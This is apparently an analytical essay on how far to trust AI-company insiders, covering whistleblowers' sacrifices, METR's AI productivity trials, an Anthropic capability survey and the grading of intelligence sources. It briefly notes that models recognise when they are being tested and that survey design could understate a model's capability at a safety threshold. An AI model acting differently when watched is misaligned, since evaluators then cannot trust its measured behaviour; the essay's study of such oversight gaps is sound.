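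If employers require a year and a half of education, an able worker spends 0.75 to raise their wage by 1, while a less able worker would have to spend 1.5 and so doesn't get the education. Education then sorts the workers correctly, even if it teaches them nothing. If employers require less than one year, everybody meets the requirement, and if they require more than two, nobody does.

Employees who give up shares to criticise a company are in a slightly different position, because those who believe their own criticism and those who don't lose the same amount but differ in what they gain. Suppose two employees would each lose $1.7 million by warning the public about a danger, and each would gain attention, job offers and respect that they value at $0.3 million. Only one believes the danger is real, and that person would pay up to $2 million for the chance to warn people.

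| | Believer | Non-believer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, work and respect | +$0.3m | +$0.3m |
| Value of giving the warning | +$2.0m | 0 |
| Lost equity | −$1.7m | −$1.7m |
| Total | +$0.6m | −$1.4m |

The believer speaks and the non-believer keeps quiet. Call the expected loss *L*, the gain that anyone would get from speaking *G*, and the extra value that a believer places on the warning *V*. Speaking out is a costly signal of belief when

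*G* < *L* < *G* + *V*

Only a believer speaks, because the loss *L* is greater than a non-believer's gain, *G*, but less than a believer's, *G* + *V*. If the loss were only $0.2 million, a non-believer could make $0.1 million by pretending to believe, so accepting the loss would not prove that the speaker was a believer.

Compensating whistleblowers doesn't necessarily make their warnings less credible. The post *AI and integrity* suggests offering them half of what they lose. In the example, this would cut the loss to $0.85 million, which a non-believer would still be unwilling to take. But a less committed believer, who values giving the warning at $1 million and would otherwise have kept quiet, would now speak. Full compensation would let the non-believer profit from speaking too.

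The relevant loss is the one the speaker expected when deciding to speak, even if it never happened. How much it matters also depends on the speaker's other wealth, since losing $1.7 million means less to someone with $50 million.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress and resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. In a comment on simeon_c's *Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he estimated that the equity he had given up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He later valued it at roughly $1.7 million in a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*. His family would have had at most about $300,000 left by those estimates.

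Kokotajlo probably kept all his vested equity in the end. After the press exposed the agreements, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. But he could not have known this in April, when OpenAI was threatening in its paperwork to cancel it. Anyone who refused a similar agreement today would expect to lose less, so their refusal would be weaker evidence.

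Kokotajlo did not advertise the sacrifice. According to AIWI, his April posts about leaving did not mention the agreement. He gave the 85% figure in May, after simeon_c asked how much he had passed up and proposed that funders reward him. Kokotajlo replied that he was "a bit scared of media attention" and unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Someone who gave up $1.7 million for publicity would have mentioned the amount sooner.

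He did gain from refusing. He became executive director of the AI Futures Project, helped organise an open letter, and was soon "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter", according to one participant in the thread. Another argued that people who had signed such agreements should not lead AI safety organisations or work on policy, so refusing may also have protected his career. He could have foreseen some of this respect, but he is less likely to have expected it to be worth most of what his family owned.

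Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, but did not yet know what he would want to say. His sacrifice is therefore strong evidence that he valued this freedom. It is weaker evidence for any particular claim he made later, because someone who thought OpenAI dishonest but its models harmless might have made the same sacrifice.

He was also still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Refusing the exit agreement left him free to give his opinions, but not to reveal the company's secrets.

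Most of what he told The New York Times in June 2024 was opinion. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human can) by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint from him in the Times article, and suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why there were so few.

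The complaint was about a safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models. Kokotajlo said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, and that the board, after learning of the tests, did nothing to stop a wider release. Some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A Microsoft spokesman replied that the tests had not used any OpenAI model.

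In April 2026 The New Yorker supported Kokotajlo's account. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Its reporters drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Some interviewees may also have been Kokotajlo's sources, so the two accounts may not be fully independent, but the documents make it harder to dismiss both as the same rumour.

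### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's loss is harder to estimate because nobody has published how many shares he gave up. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months, but employees have to stay for six before their shares vest, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. If he had stayed until early November, he would have owned shares when the company listed on 19 November. The listing made most of his former colleagues multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026).

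The timing of his departure is evidence that he felt strongly about leaving. Anthropic's plan to list its shares was public by June, and most people with an ordinary reason for leaving would have stayed another two months. The loss of shares alone doesn't show why he left, because anyone who leaves after four months loses the same shares, whether their reason is extinction risk or a bad manager.

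Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his former employer. At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether this undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro" (NDTV, *I Like Money, Bro*). After people ridiculed him online, he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He has not named the organisations, and because he made the promise under ridicule, it is weaker evidence of conviction than an unprompted one would have been.

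Keeping the shares did not give Coxon a reason to exaggerate the danger, however. If he persuaded governments to slow AI development, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value, so his warnings were against his financial interest for as long as he meant to keep the money. His answer to Reich shows that he did not want to make some sacrifices, but it does not show that he disbelieved the warning.

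Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the evening of the next day, according to Mills. He had little reason to expect so many. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had said much the same before without causing such a stir, and Coxon told AFP that he was very surprised. He now plans to work for a nonprofit, though at Stanford he did not rule out returning to an AI company. If he thought in September that he could go back, he gave up less by leaving than it appeared.

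Fortune (2026) credited him for forgoing his Anthropic shares but said his message could have been more useful. He disclosed few new facts. He told Mills that models knowing they are being tested was "just a daily fact" of working with them, but developers had already published evidence of this. His main example of danger, the attack on Hugging Face, was also public. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. This weakened his own case, so it is among his more believable statements.

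Coxon's most informative claim was that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but admit their fears in private. He made it in the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish translation. He had spent three years inside two companies, so he could have observed this himself, and colleagues could contradict him if he was wrong. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, instead replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

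### From sincerity to accuracy

It takes several steps to get from a person's sacrifice to a conclusion about AI:

1. The speaker expected to lose a lot by making the claim.
2. Someone who did not believe the claim would have refused to accept that loss.
3. The speaker therefore believes the claim.
4. The speaker would probably not believe it if it were false.
5. The claim is therefore probably true.

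A loss as large as $1.7 million is evidence that the speaker is sincere. How reliable their belief is still depends on what they could observe and how well they understood it.

People plausibly check their claims about events more carefully when they have more to lose. An employee who is about to accuse a company of skipping a safety test can reread the emails and ask whoever was supposed to run it. Someone forecasting whether AI will kill everyone in 2029 can also reread the evidence, but no document records what will happen.

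Suppose half of the people who might accuse a company of skipping a test are honest employees and half are opportunists. The honest employees make the accusation 90% of the time if the company skipped the test and 5% of the time, by mistake, if it did not. The opportunists make it 30% of the time either way. An accusation is then about 3.4 times as likely if the company skipped the test as if it did not, since (0.45 + 0.15)/(0.025 + 0.15) is about 3.4. If speaking out carries a penalty that deters all the opportunists, this ratio rises to 0.9/0.05, or 18.

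Now suppose the same people are warning of a future catastrophe. Today's evidence would look similar whether or not the catastrophe was coming, so an honest employee would give the warning 50% of the time if it was and 30% if it was not. The ratio is 1.3 with the opportunists and 1.7 without them. From a starting probability of 20%, each kind of claim has this effect:

| Claim | Probability if speaking is cheap | Probability if speaking is costly |
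|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a test | 46% | 82% |
| A catastrophe is coming | 25% | 29% |

A personal sacrifice screens out the same opportunists whether staff are reporting what has happened or forecasting what will. It adds much less credibility to a forecast, because honest people are much less reliable about the future than about the past.

When speaking out is expensive, the people who do it can even be more likely to be wrong than those who stay silent. Suppose that of 1,000 employees, 900 put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 90 put it at 20% and 10 put it at 70%. If only the last group feels strongly enough to give up a fortune to speak, the public hears 70% from people who plainly mean it, although the average estimate inside the company is 7%. The ten may be right, but their willingness to give up money doesn't show that they forecast better than the other 990.

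Part of Kokotajlo's 2024 forecast will soon be tested, and the result won't depend on what he gave up that year. By November 2026 his baseline scenario had an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, happening in 2027, according to thezvi in *AI #194*. thezvi argues that forecasters who gave such an event a real chance should lose only some credibility if it doesn't happen. Kokotajlo gave artificial general intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. A sceptic who gave it 5% would have assigned 1.9 times as much probability as Kokotajlo to the actual outcome if it doesn't arrive in time, while Kokotajlo would have assigned ten times as much as the sceptic if it does.

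### "If staff believed it, more would quit"

Sceptics can also apply the reasoning about costly signals to staff who stay. They can argue that far more staff at AI companies would resign if they really thought their work might kill everyone, and that since most stay, most do not believe it.

The argument assumes that someone who believed in the danger would see enough reason to leave, but leaving may do very little to reduce the danger, even if the danger is great. Suppose a researcher speeds up a company's work by 0.1% and the company takes three months to find an equally good replacement. Resigning would delay the company by about two hours. The researcher might put the risk of extinction at 1% or at 50% and still conclude that resigning would hardly change it.

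Coxon anticipated the objection in his thread. He conceded part of the sceptics' point, writing that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

The belief that a replacement would be worse is sound for some individuals, since a company that loses a cautious safety researcher may well hire someone who worries less. It is less convincing for a group, because a company that lost 500 researchers at once could not replace them in three months. Coxon told his Stanford audience that AI companies talk about slowing down only to prevent such an exodus. The belief is also convenient, since almost anyone with a well-paid job can tell themselves that their successor would do more harm. In his thread, Coxon argued that joining the race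 should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists.

Others stay because they hope to influence the company. According to The Irish Times, Hubinger puts the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. He kept his job after agreeing with Coxon in public. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. Saunders told the US Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. All three have publicly warned about AI, so people can work for an AI company while believing that AI is dangerous.

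Coxon is not convinced that he has more impact outside Anthropic than he would have had doing safety research there. But influence from inside has limits. Kokotajlo says he urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, that Altman claimed to agree, and that little changed. Staying in order to have influence is a most credible explanation from people who can point to objections they raised or work they changed, and a much less credible one from someone who trains larger models and says nothing.

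Staff may also have money at stake. A former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) in July that he was stressed about his vested equity, which made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth and which he could not yet sell. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They would keep vested shares if they resigned, but a wave of alarming resignations could lower the price before they could sell. If money is the main reason worried staff stay, more of them should leave once they can sell.

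Money can influence altruists too. In simeon_c's thread, someone asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing the agreement and donating his equity. Pay can also affect what people believe, since they don't like to think that their income comes from endangering everyone. The sceptics may therefore be right that some staff don't believe in the danger, but if pay causes their disbelief, it is poor evidence that the danger is small.

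The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how many employees are worried. Suppose 4% of worried employees and 2% of the others leave in a year. A company of 1,000 would lose about 30 people if half its staff were worried and about 22 if only a tenth were. An outsider could easily mistake one case for the other, because departures vary by several people from year to year for unrelated reasons.

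The sceptics' argument is stronger against extreme beliefs. An employee who is almost certain that everyone will die by 2030 has little use for shares that mature over several years, but one who shares Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% still sees a nearly 90% chance of living to spend the money.

### What happens to corporate whistleblowers

People exposed misconduct at their employers long before AI companies existed, and investigators can often find out whether they were right. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. When someone other than management exposed the fraud, it was employees in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

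These employees knew of frauds that auditors had missed, and many suffered professionally for exposing them. Among those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress, or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Most people in their position would have had good reason to keep quiet.

Dyck and his colleagues also found that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the government can receive a share of what the government recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

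But their study cannot show how often accusers are right. It started from frauds and left out cases that courts dismissed or companies settled for small sums, so an employee who made a false accusation would not appear in it. NAVEX, which runs complaint hotlines for employers, provides better evidence in its annual benchmarks. In the early 2020s, its typical client confirmed, at least in part, a little over 40% of the reports it investigated. Companies were judging complaints about themselves, so they may have rejected some true ones. Many of the reports also concerned quarrels between colleagues, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people are right about a skipped safety test.

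Companies confirm a larger share of reports from people who give their names than of anonymous reports. Employees who give their names risk retaliation, which may explain the difference by discouraging careless accusations. But investigators can also ask them for more details, which makes true reports easier to confirm.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used NAVEX's data in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. Many complaints may therefore mean that staff trust the system and that managers fix problems early. In a related analysis, they found that managers confirmed secondhand reports more often than firsthand ones, perhaps because people who report their own experience are more often party to a personal dispute. This is a reason not to dismiss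 Kokotajlo's claim about Bing just because he heard it from others.

His claim, like an ordinary corporate complaint, concerned a particular product, country and year, and documents could settle it. A reward like the one in the False Claims Act could work for such claims. It pays the whistleblower only if the case succeeds, so it mainly attracts people who have evidence. But a fund that compensated everyone who gave up equity to warn about AI would pay them the same amount whether they were right or wrong. Waiting to see who was right would not solve this problem for forecasts of human extinction.

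## Sincere reports that are wrong

Someone who gives up a fortune to issue a warning is probably sincere, but sincere, well-placed people can still be wrong. AI companies survey their staff about how much AI speeds up their work, and have used the answers to judge whether their models are close to a danger threshold. To answer, staff have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody has observed.

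### The 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects (software whose code is public). Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains the procedure. The developers picked 246 tasks from their to-do lists, splitting large projects into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens, reported the time they spent, and estimated how much time AI had saved them on the tasks where they could use it.

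Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had recorded how long the tasks took, so they were wrong about how long the tasks would have taken without AI. A task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but a developer who thought AI had saved 20% would have guessed 149 minutes.

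The trial was small, and the developers necessarily knew when they were using AI. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. This developer found it plausible that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

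AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The overestimate is a separate finding, and better tools do not necessarily make people better at judging what would have happened without the tools.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

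METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

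Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40. The average saving is 34%. If the developer withholds the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 10%.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while they worked on another, so they could not easily say how long either had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

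So there is no good recent measurement to compare with what staff say. As far as METR knows, the 2025 trial is the only study that both measured the effect of AI on people's work and asked the same people to estimate it. It found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the two, but it covered only 16 developers using old tools, so it would be a mistake to subtract 40 points from every later estimate. Some of the developers also had little practice with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff.

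### A survey about a danger threshold

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about AI several times. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and interviewed 53 people, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude. Anthropic's surveys about particular models have often been smaller.

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were too easy for the model, so the survey became Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported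 that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

In its May 2026 review, METR objected to several features of the survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. Even a unanimous "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low. METR also doubted that staff could judge what a model might do with better software, especially if they had spent little time with the model.

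The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. Anthropic told them that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could tell which answer the company expected.

Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers were alarming, which could also have distorted the result. Suppose one person in five changes their answer after a conversation, whichever answer they gave. If Anthropic had talked to all 16, about one of the five alarming answers would have become reassuring and about two of the 11 reassuring ones would have become alarming, leaving six alarming answers. Because it talked only to the five, the number of alarming answers could only fall.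 METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never directly answered the question, and this was the blank that Anthropic counted as a "no".

These flaws would all make the model look less capable, whereas the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated how useful AI was. A reader therefore can't correct every staff estimate with one rule, such as halving it.

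### Twelve times as productive

In the Slack polls of October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's most capable internal model as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports this figure as the average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, while Infobae reports it as the top of the range.

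METR discounted the polls partly because respondents had put little effort into their answers. Someone who picks a number in a chat window probably hasn't gone through last month's work and estimated how long each piece would have taken by hand.

METR's other reason, that a company does not speed up as much as its individual staff, would apply even if every answer were accurate. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes half the work 12 times faster but leaves the rest unchanged. The first 50 hours shrink to about four, the other 50 stay as they are, and the project takes about 54 hours. It goes only 1.85 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, then

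overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It gives these figures for the two rounds of polls:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 6 times faster | If it goes 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 75% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 100% | 6 | 12 |

If AI helps with half of a 100-hour project, going from 6 times to 12 times faster on that half makes the whole project only 8% faster. Even infinitely fast AI could at most double the overall speed, because the other half would still take 50 hours. At an AI company, that other half might include waiting for experiments to run, checking results and deciding what to try next.

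The figure of 1.85 is close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but the 50% is only an assumption, so the match doesn't confirm either number. The calculation does show that an employee who reports 12 and an evaluator who reports 2 can both be right.

A person's reported speedup can also be accurate but misleading if AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she finishes her usual week's work in 20 hours and spends the other 20 building interactive charts. The charts would have taken 400 hours by hand, but are worth only as much to her project as ten hours of her usual work. Without AI, everything she did that week would have taken 440 hours, so she can truthfully say she worked 11 times as fast. Yet the value of her work has risen from 40 hours' worth to 50, a factor of 1.25.

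In the August 2025 survey, 27% of the work Anthropic's staff did with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari a studiat pe*, a Romanian news report. Some of those tasks may have been very valuable, but the hours they would have taken by hand are a poor measure of their value.

### Counting code instead

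Company records avoid some of the problems of asking people. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much this had increased researchers' total output.

He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output depends on both code and other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. In his simplest model,

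research output = √(code × other work)

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa found that an eightfold increase in code would raise researchers' output by about the same amount whether or not code is a good substitute for other work. If code is of limited use without more ideas and experiments, the eightfold increase would require coding to be about 23 times faster per hour. Researchers would cut coding from half their time to about 17%, and their output would rise about 2.7 times. If extra code could easily replace other work, they would spend most of their time coding, so the same increase would require a speed-up of only about five times per hour. Their output would then rise about 2.9 times.

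Most of the disagreement is about whether the new code is as useful as the old. AI tends to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic is 1.8, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the simple model gives a 2.1-fold rise in output. Nate Rush, one of Kwa's colleagues, suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and that about half of the rest might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and only a 1.6-fold rise in output. Rush also thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric.

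Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps their research. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it wasn't, so researchers may likewise misjudge the benefit and code more than is useful. They may also code too much because coding with AI is fun. Kwa acknowledged these objections but still thought researchers' output had probably more than doubled, and he considered 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. He noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

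Progress also depends on computing power, which is one reason Anthropic could say in April 2026 that it was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that, with computing power held constant, the speed of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. If researchers worked 2.8 times as fast, research would then go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if every employee really did everything 12 times as fast, research would go only about 3.9 times as fast.

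### Why people misjudge their own speed

People may confuse effort with time. One developer in METR's follow-up compared going back to coding by hand with crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In heavy traffic the car might be no faster than walking, but it would still be less tiring. A developer may likewise remember an hour of correcting an AI's mistakes as easier than an hour of writing code, and conclude that the AI saved time. METR did not measure how much of the error in its 2025 trial came from this confusion.

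People who build a model may also raise their own estimates when they hear daily about its successes and see colleagues report large gains. A larger survey would not remove this bias, because averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person.

Staff at an organisation can also be unusually sceptical. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly from outside the AI companies, and found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, or they may have overcorrected. METR weakly favoured the first explanation. But if the trial can influence METR's staff, then working among people who expect AI to transform research can influence Anthropic's.

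Enthusiasts may also be more likely to answer surveys. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Suppose half of a company's staff think AI makes them twice as productive and the other half think it makes them six times as productive. The average estimate is 4. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second answer a poll, the average in the poll is 5.2, even though everyone answered honestly.

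### Better questions

METR's survey measured speed and value separately. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Value is harder to estimate, but it is closer to what a company needs to know to judge whether AI is accelerating its research.

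Asking about value does not prevent exaggeration. Seven respondents gave answers of ten or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Comparing answers to similar questions can expose confusion, but it can miss overestimates because someone may overestimate AI's help consistently.

For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, and using larger samples. Managers see less of each person's day, but they can compare a team's results with those of the year before. To avoid the faults of the Opus 4.6 survey, METR suggested neutral wording and either an answer option such as "less than 1%" or a space to enter any percentage. Anthropic could also follow up with everyone, or with a random selection, so that revised answers could raise or lower the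 result.

Asking the same people the same questions over time would also help. If staff always overstate their speed by half, a reported rise from 6 to 12 still means their true speed has doubled. But the overstatement may grow as people give AI more tasks they would never have done by hand, so a company would need to check some answers against another kind of evidence.

Records of people's work with AI agents are one such check. METR (2026) used the messages people typed to estimate how long they had spent working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This avoids relying on people's memory of the time they spent, but it still requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI.

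Only an experiment can show how people work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to agree to work without AI. It could also set the tasks itself so that developers could not hold back those where AI helps most, but such tasks might be less like their real work.

METR also asked people in its survey what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but nobody had to pay, and METR considers the result weak evidence. It has suggested making the choice real by taking away some people's tools for a month. An AI company could try this with a few dozen volunteers. If staff really are 12 times as productive with AI, the company would lose eleven-twelfths of each volunteer's output that month. A company that readily agreed would therefore probably not believe the figure.

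## How analysts judge witnesses to closed states

Outsiders cannot survey an AI company's staff, or take away their tools for a month, unless the company agrees. Historians, social scientists and intelligence officers faced the same obstacle when they studied the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and North Korea, whose governments controlled who could enter, leave and ask questions. They relied on informants, refugees and invited visitors. Sometimes an invasion, an opened archive or a survivor's memoir later showed whether a witness had been right.

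### Grading the source and the story

During the Second World War, British naval intelligence began to mark each report with a letter and a number. NATO adopted this system, known as the Admiralty code:

| Letter | The source is | Number | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | confirmed by other sources |
| B | usually reliable | 2 | probably true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
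| D | not usually reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | improbable |
| F | impossible to judge | 6 | impossible to judge |

The letter records how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. A new source gets an F, which means only that there is no record. The number shows how likely the analyst thinks this particular report is, given everything else they know. Because the two ratings are separate, a false rumour that an excellent source passes on in good faith can be rated A5, while news from a habitual liar can be rated E1 if others confirm it.

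Grading the source and the report separately prevents an analyst from counting the same evidence twice. If a report has an even chance of being true before anyone considers its source, and the source is good enough to multiply the odds by 4, the probability should rise to 80%. But if the officer grading the report has already raised its grade to "probably true" because of the source's reputation, an analyst who adjusts for the source again will put the probability at 94%.

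Officers find it hard to judge a source's reliability separately from the accuracy of its information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. The rest expected a reliable source's information to be accurate and an unreliable source's to be wrong. The numbers the captains assigned to the grades were fairly consistent across tasks but differed widely between captains, so a grade such as B3 could mean quite different things to its writer and its reader.

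Samet also describes an earlier study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports graded during an army field exercise. The letter matched the number (A1, B2, C3 and so on) in 87% of the reports, and 74% were graded B2. Some matching is reasonable, because good sources bring more true reports, but a reader learns little from a grade that three-quarters of reports receive. In a follow-up, officers' letters differed from their school's official answers about 15% of the time, and their numbers differed 49% of the time. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help.

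Samet proposed replacing the separate grades for source and story with a single probability that the report is true, taking the source into account. That would stop the double counting, but it would hide whether the doubt was about the source or the story. An analyst who doubts the source should look into the person's past, and one who doubts the story should look for a document or a photograph.

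Neither scale directly measures whether a source is in a position to know what he reports. A clerk who has been right about grain deliveries for ten years earns an A, and could keep that rating when he repeats gossip about missiles.

### Interviewing people who left

Between September 1950 and May 1951, the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, funded by the US Air Force, interviewed Soviet refugees in West Germany and Austria. *A Guide to Working with the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social* (Brandenberger, 2020) puts the total at 707 interviews with 331 people, including some further interviews in New York. A refugee might talk for 12 hours over three days, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953), and more than 2,800 people filled in questionnaires.

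These refugees were not typical Soviet citizens. About 80% had been arrested or had a relative who had been, and only 6% admitted to having been members or candidate members of the Communist Party. The team had found them through newspaper advertisements, small payments and middlemen from an émigré institute in Munich. But The Harvard Crimson noted that the Germans had taken most of them out of the country against their will, as prisoners of war or workers, so they had not left because they hated the regime. Their opinions may have mattered more at the end of the war, when the Allies sent millions of displaced Soviet citizens home and these people managed to stay abroad.

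The team therefore had to ask how far hostility had affected what the refugees said. One check is to compare the more hostile respondents with the less hostile. If 60% of the mildest critics and 62% of the fiercest say that factory managers falsified their output figures, hatred of the regime probably did not produce the story. But if 15% of the mildest and 75% of the fiercest say that the regime is about to collapse, the prediction probably reflects mainly how they feel.

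The check cannot detect a bias that everyone in the sample shares, such as a wish to please the Americans who might let them stay, because it leaves no difference between the groups. A difference does not prove bias either, because experience can cause hostility. Former prisoners will be angrier than other refugees and will also describe more brutality in the camps, because they were there. A fair comparison is between hostile and mild people with the same access, such as two former prisoners from the same camp.

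A generation later, the Soviet Interview Project built such comparisons into its design. It interviewed 2,793 recent emigrants to the United States, nearly all in 1983. Its director, Millar (1984), reports in *Politics, Work and Daily Life in the USSR* that the project drew them at random from a list of 33,618, and that 79% of those it could approach took part. When asked why they had emigrated, 48% mentioned family or friends, 46% religion or ethnicity, 43% politics and 27% economics, with more than one reason allowed. Fewer than 1% had been activists of any unconventional kind. Anderson (1986) explains that the project asked about emigration mainly to control for biased answers.

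The interviewers also asked people to describe their "last normal period", the five years before the decision to emigrate disrupted their lives. Someone who applied to leave might lose a job or friends, and could easily mistake this treatment for ordinary Soviet life.

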